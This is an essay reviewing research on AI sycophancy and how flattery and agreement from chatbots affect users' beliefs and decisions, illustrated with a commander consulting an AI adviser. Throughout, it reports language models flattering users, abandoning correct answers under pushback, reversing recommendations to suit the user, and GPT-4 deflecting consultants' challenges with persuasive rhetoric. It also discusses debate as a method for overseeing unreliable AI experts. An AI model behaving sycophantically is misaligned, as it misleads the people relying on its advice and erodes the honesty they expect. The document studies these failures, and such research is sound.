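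Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They noticed some of the difference in results, as they thought they had improved the program more with the corrective chatbot and gave it more credit for suggesting alternatives. But several blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no other ideas because the questions hadn't been open enough. Another student kept disagreeing with a correct explanation from the corrective chatbot and rated the chatbot as less reliable. A commander could make the same mistake about an adviser that rightly warns against a favourite plan.

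Bo and colleagues' experiment probably overstates the damage that ordinary sycophancy does to performance. They instructed one chatbot to be sycophantic, and a separate model with access to the solutions told both chatbots which of the student's beliefs were wrong. The corrective chatbot was therefore better informed than an honest adviser would usually be. The students also had to state their theories first. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved much the same when people simply asked what was wrong with the program.

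The low rate of detection is harder to dismiss, because the students had used both chatbots within 90 minutes, though on different programs, and the interviewer asked them directly whether the two had differed. Someone who uses a single adviser can't make that comparison. Tone may not help users much in detecting flattery either, because a corrective chatbot can also praise them. In one of Bo and colleagues' examples, it says "Great idea" before correcting the misconception. Some students said they treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign, but others found it encouraging.

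### How some users detect it

Some people do notice when chatbots are sycophantic. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025, to find out how users said they had recognised sycophancy. Many had noticed stock praise at the start of replies. Others had tested the chatbot. One person deliberately suggested bad business ideas and found that the chatbot supported them all. Some pretended to be somebody else, while others compared the answers with those of other chatbots, older versions, search engines or books. Some noticed that the chatbot contradicted itself when they reworded a question.

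This doesn't conflict with the finding that most of Bo and colleagues' students missed the sycophancy. The users' posts came from a search for posts related to sycophancy, so they can't show how many users miss it. The researchers who collected the posts also didn't check whether the users were right. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic, but OpenAI began withdrawing an update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The user may have had a different April version in mind, but such memories are weak evidence about a model.

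The users' checks tend to fail on the subjects they know least about. Someone who tests a chatbot with a bad business idea has to know that the idea is bad. One student in Bo and colleagues' experiment pointed out that wrong information is easy to spot in a field you know well, but couldn't spot it in the experiment. A commander who knows rivers but not the local soil could catch the adviser praising a foolish crossing point but miss its mistake about the soil on the far bank.

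Testing the adviser on a familiar subject is also a risky way to judge it on an unfamiliar one. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, models reversed their view to suit the user far more often on some subjects than on others. The difficulty of the test matters too. If a firm prior view protects a model against sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues' account of training implies, the adviser may reject an absurd plan and still give in on a doubtful one. A commander who saw it object to crossing below a waterfall would learn little about whether it was being candid about tonight's ford.

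Comparing several systems requires less knowledge, but their errors may not be independent. Kaddour and colleagues tested three rival models, and when all three made the same forecast about a task, they were usually wrong. And if the commander pastes the same message into each system, every system's input includes the commander's expectation that the crossing will succeed.

Users can look for contradictions in an adviser's answers even when they don't know the right answer. If the adviser recommends crossing to someone who favours crossing and waiting to someone who favours waiting, it is probably following the user's view. But the user has to be suspicious enough to ask twice. A commander who finds a contradiction knows not to rely on the adviser's endorsement, but still doesn't know whether to cross.

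### One adviser or two opposed ones

Goldman suggested that a novice can learn something from watching two experts argue. Michael and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. People judged answers to hard questions about a passage they hadn't read. They relied on experts who had read it and could quote short extracts. In one arrangement, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was right half the time. In the other, two experts argued for opposing answers. Judges were right 74% of the time with one expert and 84% of the time with two.

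Debate became more reliable when the experts were more skilled, but consultancy, in which a single expert advises the judge, became less reliable. Judges did better with human debaters than with the AI debaters of the time, but worse with human consultants than with AI ones. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the judges' errors with human consultants to the consultants obscuring relevant evidence. If the pattern holds, a lone adviser becomes harder to judge as it gets better at arguing.

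Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the experts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who read a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without that help. Making the debaters more persuasive helped non-expert judges find the truth.

A follow-up by Kenton and colleagues (2024), *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with weaker language models. Debate again led to better judgements than a single consultant who had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. The study supports the finding that opposed advisers lead to better judgements than a single one, but it adds no evidence about human judges.

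Judging was probably easier in these experiments than it is for the commander at the river. The experts could quote a text that contained the answers, which an adviser predicting the outcome of tomorrow's crossing cannot do. The judges also knew that a lone expert might be arguing for the wrong answer. They had no plan of their own to defend, whereas the commander already favours crossing, so an adviser that argues for it has less persuading to do.

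## Experiments on what flattery and agreement do to decisions

Flattery from a computer can please people even when they know it is empty. In *Silicon Sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them either praise or generic feedback. Some of those who got praise knew that it had nothing to do with how well they were doing. They still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than people who got generic feedback did. Their reactions resembled those of people who believed the praise was sincere. A commander may therefore enjoy hearing "excellent plan" even while knowing that it means nothing.

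Fogg and Nass measured feelings and opinions, and their computer offered only praise. A language model can also supply arguments for what the user already wants to do. Several research groups have recently tested whether this changes what people believe, intend or choose, and their results conflict.

### Disputes with other people

Some of the clearest harm appears when people ask AI about disputes in which they may have behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans did.

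That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average result for the three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate there was zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong by other users. The models also endorsed 47% of actions in a set that included deception and self-harm.

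Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to argue. In their own experiment, which covered a different topic and did not use Reddit, ordinary people and an AI system gave advice in live chats under similar instructions. The AI still affirmed what the person it advised was inclined to do far more often than the human advisers did, in 87% of chats compared with 47%.

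Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had voted at fault in a dispute, but didn't know the result of the vote. They read a reply that either affirmed the person's conduct or agreed with the vote. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. In all three experiments, participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how ratings differed between participants who received sycophantic replies and those who didn't.

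| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with varied source | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat probably best reflects ordinary use, because participants discussed something that had happened to them and the sycophantic chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. The effects were also smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own conflicts than about a stranger's.

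Sycophantic replies had much the same effect in a flat, machine-like style as in a warm, human one. Participants also reacted similarly whether the reply was labelled as written by a person or by an AI. But the effects were stronger among participants who thought the source was objective. If this applies to planning systems, a commander who asks the vendor for a drier style would be no safer, and might be worse off if that style made the adviser seem more objective.

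The effect may be partly due to what the sycophantic chatbot left out. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or address that person's perspective. If a commander who had overruled the engineers asked such an adviser whether the decision was reasonable, the reply might leave out the engineers' reasons.

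### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political views with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans either discussed gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o or talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). The researchers told one version to validate the participant's view, told another to question it, and gave the third neither instruction. The second experiment used a newer model and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

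Short conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Together with Cheng and colleagues' finding about objectivity, this is worrying, since people may see an adviser as objective because it agrees with them and then give its agreement more weight as a result.

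The third experiment tested facts and validation separately, with some chatbots giving facts that supported or opposed the participant's view and others only validating it or disagreeing with it. One-sided facts accounted for most of the sycophantic chatbots' effect on how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation accounted for their effect on enjoyment. By analogy, the word "excellent" might make the commander enjoy the consultation, but a list of reasons to cross that omits the current would change the commander's judgement more.

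### Evidence picked to fit a guess

One-sided facts can mislead even people who reason perfectly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths explain how this happens and test the idea with a puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, while a chatbot gave them further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people in such puzzles first guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two".

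In a simplified version of the task, the numbers run from 2 to 20 and may repeat. The broad rule, any three even numbers, allows 1,000 sequences, and the narrow rule, even numbers that go up by two, allows only eight of them. A person who thinks the two rules equally likely now sees 8-10-12. If the chatbot had drawn this sequence at random from all those that fit the true rule, its probability would be 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. The likelihood ratio would be 125, so the person should become more than 99% sure of the narrow rule. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fitted the person's guess, the person would have seen such a sequence under either rule. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the sequence is no evidence for either rule.

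Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let h be a possible rule and d₀ what the person has already seen. The person states a guess, drawn in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot supplies an example d₁ that it has drawn from the cases the guess predicts. If the person treats d₁ as a fair sample, then on average over guesses and examples

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

A large group of such people gets no closer to the truth. If 30% favoured the right rule before the chat, about 30% will favour it afterwards, but individuals tend to become surer of their first guess as they see more examples. Precedents for a river crossing can mislead in the same way. If the adviser lists three successful night crossings because the commander hopes to cross at night, the commander may take them for a fair sample of night crossings.

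In the experiment, 557 people got examples over three rounds from GPT-5.1, which followed one of five sets of instructions.

| The chatbot's examples or manner | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Enthusiastic validation, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

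People whose chatbot had no special instructions found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random examples. Their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was told to be sycophantic. So a chatbot's ordinary behaviour can be enough to mislead people when it chooses which evidence they see.

The experiment supports the theory less firmly on its central comparison, because the difference between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Of the people who saw random examples, 16% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess. This could have distorted the comparison between these two groups, but probably not enough to account for the fivefold difference. Nobody attempted the puzzle without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the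 default chatbot left people worse off than they would have been alone.

### Choices that moved away from the first inclination

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include decisions made without AI and got nearly the opposite result. About 1,500 American adults each completed ten of 30 tasks from economics and related fields. The tasks included investing money, estimating a tax bill, setting production levels under uncertain demand, and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Most tasks paid a small amount that depended on the choice.

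For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or to talk to a more sycophantic one. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Both versions ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The gap should grow if agreement pushes people further the way they already leaned. It was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat and about 0.22 smaller, or roughly a fifth, after a chat with the ordinary chatbot. After a chat with the more sycophantic chatbot, it was only 0.03 smaller, a difference that could easily be chance.

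The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. It flattered and agreed with people on average in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. But people probably already had reasons for the choice they favoured, so they may have learned more from the ordinary chatbot's opposing considerations than from its more numerous supporting ones. When one participant was inclined to sign up for more paid counting jobs, the chatbot said that this could bring in more money, then warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected.

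Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, few of whom expected this result. Of these, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only six predicted both that it would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would work against the narrowing.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, since the right choice may be extreme. If a full crossing is the best plan, a chat that leads the commander to send half the force makes the decision worse. But on tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat than without one. The extra minutes of thinking could explain some of the improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann argue against this explanation, noting that the content of the conversations mattered and that tasks with longer deliberation showed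 no larger effects.

Some of the benefit may have come from clearing up misunderstandings. The gap shrank by 0.36 standard deviations among people who had made a mistake on comprehension questions about the task, and by 0.19 among the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. A commander who already knows the river well might gain less from an ordinary chatbot.

The narrowing also fits the theory that decision-makers can discount agreement. People who allow for an adviser's sycophancy should learn less from a more sycophantic adviser but not be misled, and the more sycophantic chatbot did leave choices about where they would have been without it. People's certainty fits the theory less well. Both versions of the chatbot made people surer that they had chosen well, and the more sycophantic one increased their certainty more, although it appeared to reduce errors by less. People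 who discounted correctly should have been less sure after the less informative conversation than after the other one.

### A real donation

Maier and colleagues found no effect of either AI or human advice on choices. Their participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided how much of it to give to a malaria charity, and the researchers promised to carry out the winners' decisions. About 150 people discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, a similar number discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without advice. The researchers told participants truthfully whether their adviser was a machine or a person, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had talked to one.

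The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. The reported figures are consistent with AI advice doing anything from lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1, compared with no advice.

An average can also hide opposite changes. If agreement led generous people to give £10 more and reluctant people to give £10 less, the average could stay the same. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this by grouping people by their initial preference. Maier and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison with the no-advice group, because they didn't ask that group for an initial preference. Among people who got advice, the initial preference strongly predicted the final donation. The two studies therefore conflict less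 than they appear to.

The AI did change its own position. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to the charity all 20 times. In chats where it suggested an amount to a participant, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. This resembles the river adviser's reversal, but some of the change was probably reasonable, since how much of their own money people should give away depends partly on what they want.

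### Approval and accuracy

Whether people liked sycophancy also varied between studies. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, according to the preprint, and trusted the AI more. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

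Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance.

These preferences are compatible if ordinary chatbots already agree about as much as people want. People would then prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that challenges them, but gain nothing from more agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this more directly with four versions of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no instructions about its manner.

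All four versions answered 53% to 54% of difficult exam questions correctly when no one argued with them. On another set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, the version instructed to be accurate was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

The accurate version did not get the best ratings. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version 3.7 out of 5 for respectfulness on average, and the strongly sycophantic one 4.5. They also trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one. The ordinary and sycophantic versions got similar ratings. A headquarters that chose the system its officers found most satisfactory could therefore reject the one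 best able to hold to a correct warning.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so the participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. The researchers' instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement. If so, a more tactful version might get higher ratings without being less accurate.

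### Confidence and skipped checks

Agreement can also lead a decision-maker to skip a check, and comparing final choices may not reveal this. Few of the experiments let people choose whether to check, but some measured something similar.

In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. They also expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand. In a three-week study with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used the neutral one. Neither study shows that anyone made a worse decision, but a commander who felt the same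 way might see less reason to wake the engineers, who are most likely to know about the ford.

Naveed and Fain asked another 198 people to draft two emails, get feedback from an assigned version of the AI and revise their drafts. Those with the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one, but an AI grader rated the final emails similar in quality. Extra work after criticism doesn't always improve the result, especially on easy tasks, and a complaint about noisy neighbours probably has fewer hidden faults than a crossing plan.

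### Why the results differ

The studies may have reached conflicting results because they used different comparison groups, measured different outcomes, covered different topics, and tested AI systems with different amounts of sycophancy. The table labels an AI "instructed" if it was told to agree and "ordinary" if it was not.

| Study | Compared with | Sycophancy | Outcome | Result of sycophancy |
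|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | AI that didn't take the user's side | Sycophantic replies or an instructed chatbot | Views of a dispute, intentions | More conviction, less willingness to repair |
| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable AI, or a chat about pets | Both | Political attitudes | Instructed AI made views more extreme |
| Batista and Griffiths | Other kinds of examples | Both | Solving a puzzle | Ordinary AI led to few solutions |
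| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Both | Choices, mostly paid | Ordinary AI narrowed the gap, instructed AI didn't change it |
| Maier and colleagues | Human advice or none | Ordinary | Real donation | No detectable change |
| Naveed and Fain | AI told to be accurate | Both | Opinions, emails | No detectable difference in opinion change or quality |

The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the difference between the two teams' results. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that didn't, so the first may have strengthened people's conviction, the second may have weakened it, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who used a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective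 less, than those who used a neutral one. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic AI felt more certain than those with the challenging AI, but no more certain than those with the neutral one.

Naveed and Fain's results support the same conclusion. People's confidence in their opinion fell in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% with the ordinary one, although the evidence for an overall difference among the four versions was borderline. Some of the apparent harm from sycophancy may therefore be the absence of a useful challenge. That is still a loss for a commander who could have had an honest adviser, but it matters less to one who would otherwise have decided alone.

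This can't explain everything, because Rathje and colleagues also had a group that talked about pets, and Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot did not widen the gap even compared with no chat.

The idea that sycophancy affects beliefs but not choices has less support, though it is plausible that people express stronger opinions after a flattering chat and become careful again when money is involved. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured beliefs. The ordinary chatbot did not make people with opposite leanings diverge in their confidence about which direction was right, and it brought their estimates of what other people would choose closer together. If sycophancy changed only beliefs, both gaps should have grown.

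The effect of sycophancy may depend on the subject, but the data don't fit a simple division between facts and values. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with and without a correct answer, or between moral tasks and others. However, none of their tasks asked people to judge their own past behaviour or defend a political identity, and they suggest that sycophancy could do more damage where people's identity or ego is involved. An AI also hears only the user's side of a quarrel, whereas it can bring its own knowledge to a tax calculation. To test whether the subject matters, a study would need to use the same AI and the same comparison group for personal and impersonal subjects, which none of these studies did.

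The amount of sycophancy is the best-supported explanation, because two studies varied it while holding the subject constant. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, instructing the AI to support the user's leaning removed most of the narrowing. They also note that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes, whereas chatbots instructed to be sycophantic sometimes did. Ordinary chatbots may therefore not have the effects researchers found with deliberately sycophantic ones.

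How much information the AI supplies that could change the user's mind explains these results better than whether it was given special instructions. In Batista and Griffiths' puzzle, people depended on the chatbot for examples, and they rarely found the rule even when it chose them without special instructions. In the economic tasks, 38% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. Across those tasks, the share of supporting considerations predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Rathje and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by randomly assigning people to chatbots with or without facts.

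In Conlon and Schwardmann's results, the narrowing was about 0.11 standard deviations weaker for every additional 10 percentage points of supporting considerations. If that trend continued, the benefit would disappear when a little over 80% of the considerations supported the user. This rough estimate comes from differences between tasks and versions of the chatbot, so it shouldn't be used as a safety limit. A single omitted fact can also matter more than the overall share of supporting considerations. An adviser that gave four good reasons for crossing and four minor drawbacks would look balanced, but would still mislead the commander if it left out the washed-out ford.

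The river adviser is a harder case than the ordinary chatbot in the economic tasks because it reverses its own recommendation and boasts of its expertise. Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether the AI favoured considerations on the user's side, which it can do without reversing its recommendation. None of these studies combined a boast of expertise with sycophantic agreement.

None of these experiments involved commanders or decisions about lives. Most participants were members of the public recruited online, the conversations usually lasted minutes, and the largest prize was £97. A commander has more reason to look for errors and may have staff who will object. But a commander also has a plan and a reputation to defend, so the situation is more like the disputes Cheng and colleagues studied than a tax calculation. Higher stakes could make the commander either more careful or more eager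 for reassurance, and these experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

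## Studies of executives, consultants and teams

Chief executives, like commanders, answer for the results of their decisions, and people often flatter them. How executives respond to human flatterers is therefore some guide to how a commander would respond to a flattering AI.

### Chief executives and human flatterers

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, followed 451 chief executives of US companies with sales over $100 million. They surveyed the executives in January 2001 and also collected replies from 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with them.

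These directors and managers reported that, over the previous year, they had complimented the chief executive an average of 3.6 times in a way that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight on a strategic issue. They had also agreed with the executive's view on strategy an average of 3.3 times without fully sharing it. Their survey responses are close to a neutral answer from a human adviser, because they were telling the researchers what they hadn't told the executive.

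Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking the executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership against those of other chief executives, then subtracting the directors' and managers' ratings. They measured change in strategy over the next two years from each company's spending, debt and range of products.

Executives who received more flattery and agreement tended to be more overconfident (correlation 0.24). When their companies were doing worse than competitors, the overconfident executives changed strategy less. The overall correlation between flattery and later strategic change was −0.29. Both correlations are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation, but companies that changed less tended to perform worse afterwards. At companies already performing badly, the researchers' model implied that one standard deviation more flattery ultimately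 raised an executive's likelihood of dismissal by 64%.

Park and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much executives were flattered and how often people gave them negative information about matters such as company performance, competitors and how well the strategy was working in practice. Their explanation is that overconfident executives get bad news but blame poor results on market conditions or on subordinates' mistakes in carrying out the strategy. Similarly, a flattered commander could read the engineers' warning about the far bank and decide that the engineers were too cautious.

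This differs somewhat from Rathje and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, where one-sided facts affected people's views more than validation did. But those conversations were short and about public issues, whereas the executives had received a year of praise for their own judgement. An AI adviser could omit the current and also praise the commander's judgement, and the effects might add up.

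Feeling responsible for their company's strategy did not protect the executives from flattery's effects. All but two said they felt at least somewhat responsible. Park and colleagues argue that people who feel they own a strategy find it harder to blame it for poor results. But because nearly everyone felt responsible, the study can't show whether executives who felt less responsible would have done better or worse.

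A survey also can't show for certain that flattery caused the overconfidence, because overconfident executives may encourage people to flatter them. Park and colleagues' main results held when they controlled for earlier overconfidence among the 313 executives with enough data, and separately for a measure of narcissism. They also found almost no correlation between flattery and colleagues' opinion of an executive's ability, so the flattered executives weren't simply the weak ones. Some other trait could still explain both the flattery and the reluctance to change. The researchers combined praise and agreement in one scale, so the results don't show which of the two mattered more.

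The flatterers were mostly outside directors and managers of other companies. Subordinates made up a small share, and leaving them out didn't change the results. Park and colleagues suggest that executives readily accept praise from such people because they regard them as experts on strategy. If so, an AI's praise could be more effective when the commander believes its claim to be the best planner in the field. The survey included no AI, and the researchers didn't vary how expert the flatterers seemed.

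### Executives forecasting a share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of the share price of Nvidia, a maker of AI chips, and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month later. They randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

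*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved.

Random assignment makes the difference in optimism fairly convincing. The result for accuracy is weaker, because it depends heavily on which way one share price moved. In an invented example, both groups first forecast $140, then the ChatGPT group raises its forecast to $145 and the discussion group lowers its forecast to $138. If the price ends at $130, the ChatGPT group's error has grown from $10 to $15 and the discussion group's has shrunk to $8. If the price ends at $155, the ChatGPT group has improved and the discussion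 group has got worse. The researchers would need to test more shares over more months, because adding participants wouldn't solve this problem.

The evidence on confidence is also indirect. People who had used ChatGPT became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. A forecast of $142.37 may well reflect overconfidence, but the person may also have copied the figure from the screen.

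Nobody measured whether ChatGPT flattered the executives or agreed with their forecasts, so the experiment is not direct evidence about sycophancy. The model may have given the same optimistic answer to everyone. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), the finance professor Clifton Green reported that language models asked to rank shares tend to assume that past returns will continue, and that rewording the request reduced this bias only modestly. If ChatGPT made the same assumption with the executives, its advice could have been wrong without being sycophantic.

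The comparison also combines two differences, because one group used ChatGPT alone while the other talked to colleagues without it. The study had no group that reconsidered alone without ChatGPT, and none that discussed ChatGPT's answer together. The discussions may therefore explain some of the result. ARPU's *The Overconfidence Engine* quotes the researchers' suggestion that executives moderated their forecasts because nobody wanted to look naively optimistic. In a headquarters where officers are more afraid of looking timid, discussion could make the plan more optimistic.

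In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, members of the public made slightly smaller errors after an ordinary chat. The executives got no such benefit, but the tasks differ too much to show what effect seniority had.

### Consultants who challenged the model

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tried to expose weak recommendations from GPT-4 by questioning it. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* how the model's replies changed as the consultants pressed it.

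At first, GPT-4 added statistics and other support for its recommendation. If a consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned still more, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. It might tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" while continuing to defend its own. A model can therefore flatter people when it refuses to change its answer as well as when it agrees with them. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and agreement have different sources inside a model.

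Published accounts of this study's size seem to count different things. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, which is probably the whole group. Walsh gives 72, the number who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. Skills4Good AI, a less authoritative source, mentions 132 validation attempts. If all three figures are right, about 30% of the consultants tried to validate the answers, a little under twice each on average. Walsh links the total of 4,339 prompts to the 72, which would be about 60 each. Dividing the prompts among all 244 consultants gives about 18 each, which seems more plausible for a single task.

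The low share of consultants who challenged the model may be as important as how it responded. If about 70% never questioned its answer in the chat, their training didn't make checking automatic, though some may have checked the answer outside the chat by going back to the company's data.

The replies may not have been manipulation. Many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, and a model that responds with more reasons is doing what they asked. Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, and notes that a business student might also defend a recommendation against an expert and that the model dates from 2023. The researchers observed how GPT-4 responded to challenges, but they didn't compare it with a model that responded differently. Walsh's account gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation because of the extra arguments.

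Other evidence from BCG suggests that professional skill doesn't prevent mistakes with AI. Fortune (2023) reported an experiment with more than 750 BCG consultants, in which those using GPT-4 did 40% better on a creative product task but 23% worse on a business problem involving performance data and interviews. The experiment tested AI assistance in general, so the decline can't be attributed to flattery or persuasion.

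### Yielding to the user and defending an answer

GPT-4's defense of its answers seems to conflict with the many tests in which models gave up sound answers to suit the user. One likely explanation is that the users challenged the models in different ways. A user who says "I think the answer is B" supplies an answer for the model to adopt, but after "How did you get that?" the easiest response is to give more reasons for the existing answer. Shapira and colleagues argue that models tend to give weight to whatever is in their context. If so, a model may also give weight to its own previous recommendation and the arguments for it, since these are part of the context. Nobody has tested this explanation on the consultants' conversations.

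The two tendencies can also occur in the same conversation. The commander writes that the crossing will probably succeed, and the adviser yields and recommends crossing. When the commander has second thoughts and asks whether the current is too strong, the adviser defends its recommendation by listing successful crossings and calculating marching times. The adviser took its position from the commander and then supplied arguments for it, so the plan has not had the independent expert test it appears to have had.

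In both cases the commander learns little from the adviser's reaction about whether the advice is right. As an example with invented rates, suppose the commander thinks a recommendation has a 50% chance of being right and challenges it. If the adviser stands firm 95% of the time when it is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, its firmness should raise the commander's estimate only to 53%. If another adviser gives in 70% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, its giving in should lower the estimate only to 47%. As with agreement, the reaction is useful only to the extent that it differs between right and wrong answers.

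A commander who doesn't know these rates could mistake the first adviser's firm defence for well-founded confidence and drop a correct objection. The commander could also take the second adviser's quick surrender as an admission that its first answer was careless, and so reject good advice because of a mistaken objection.

### How persuasive an AI can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at arguing. In three experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved participants' ratings than an AI chat on a neutral topic did.

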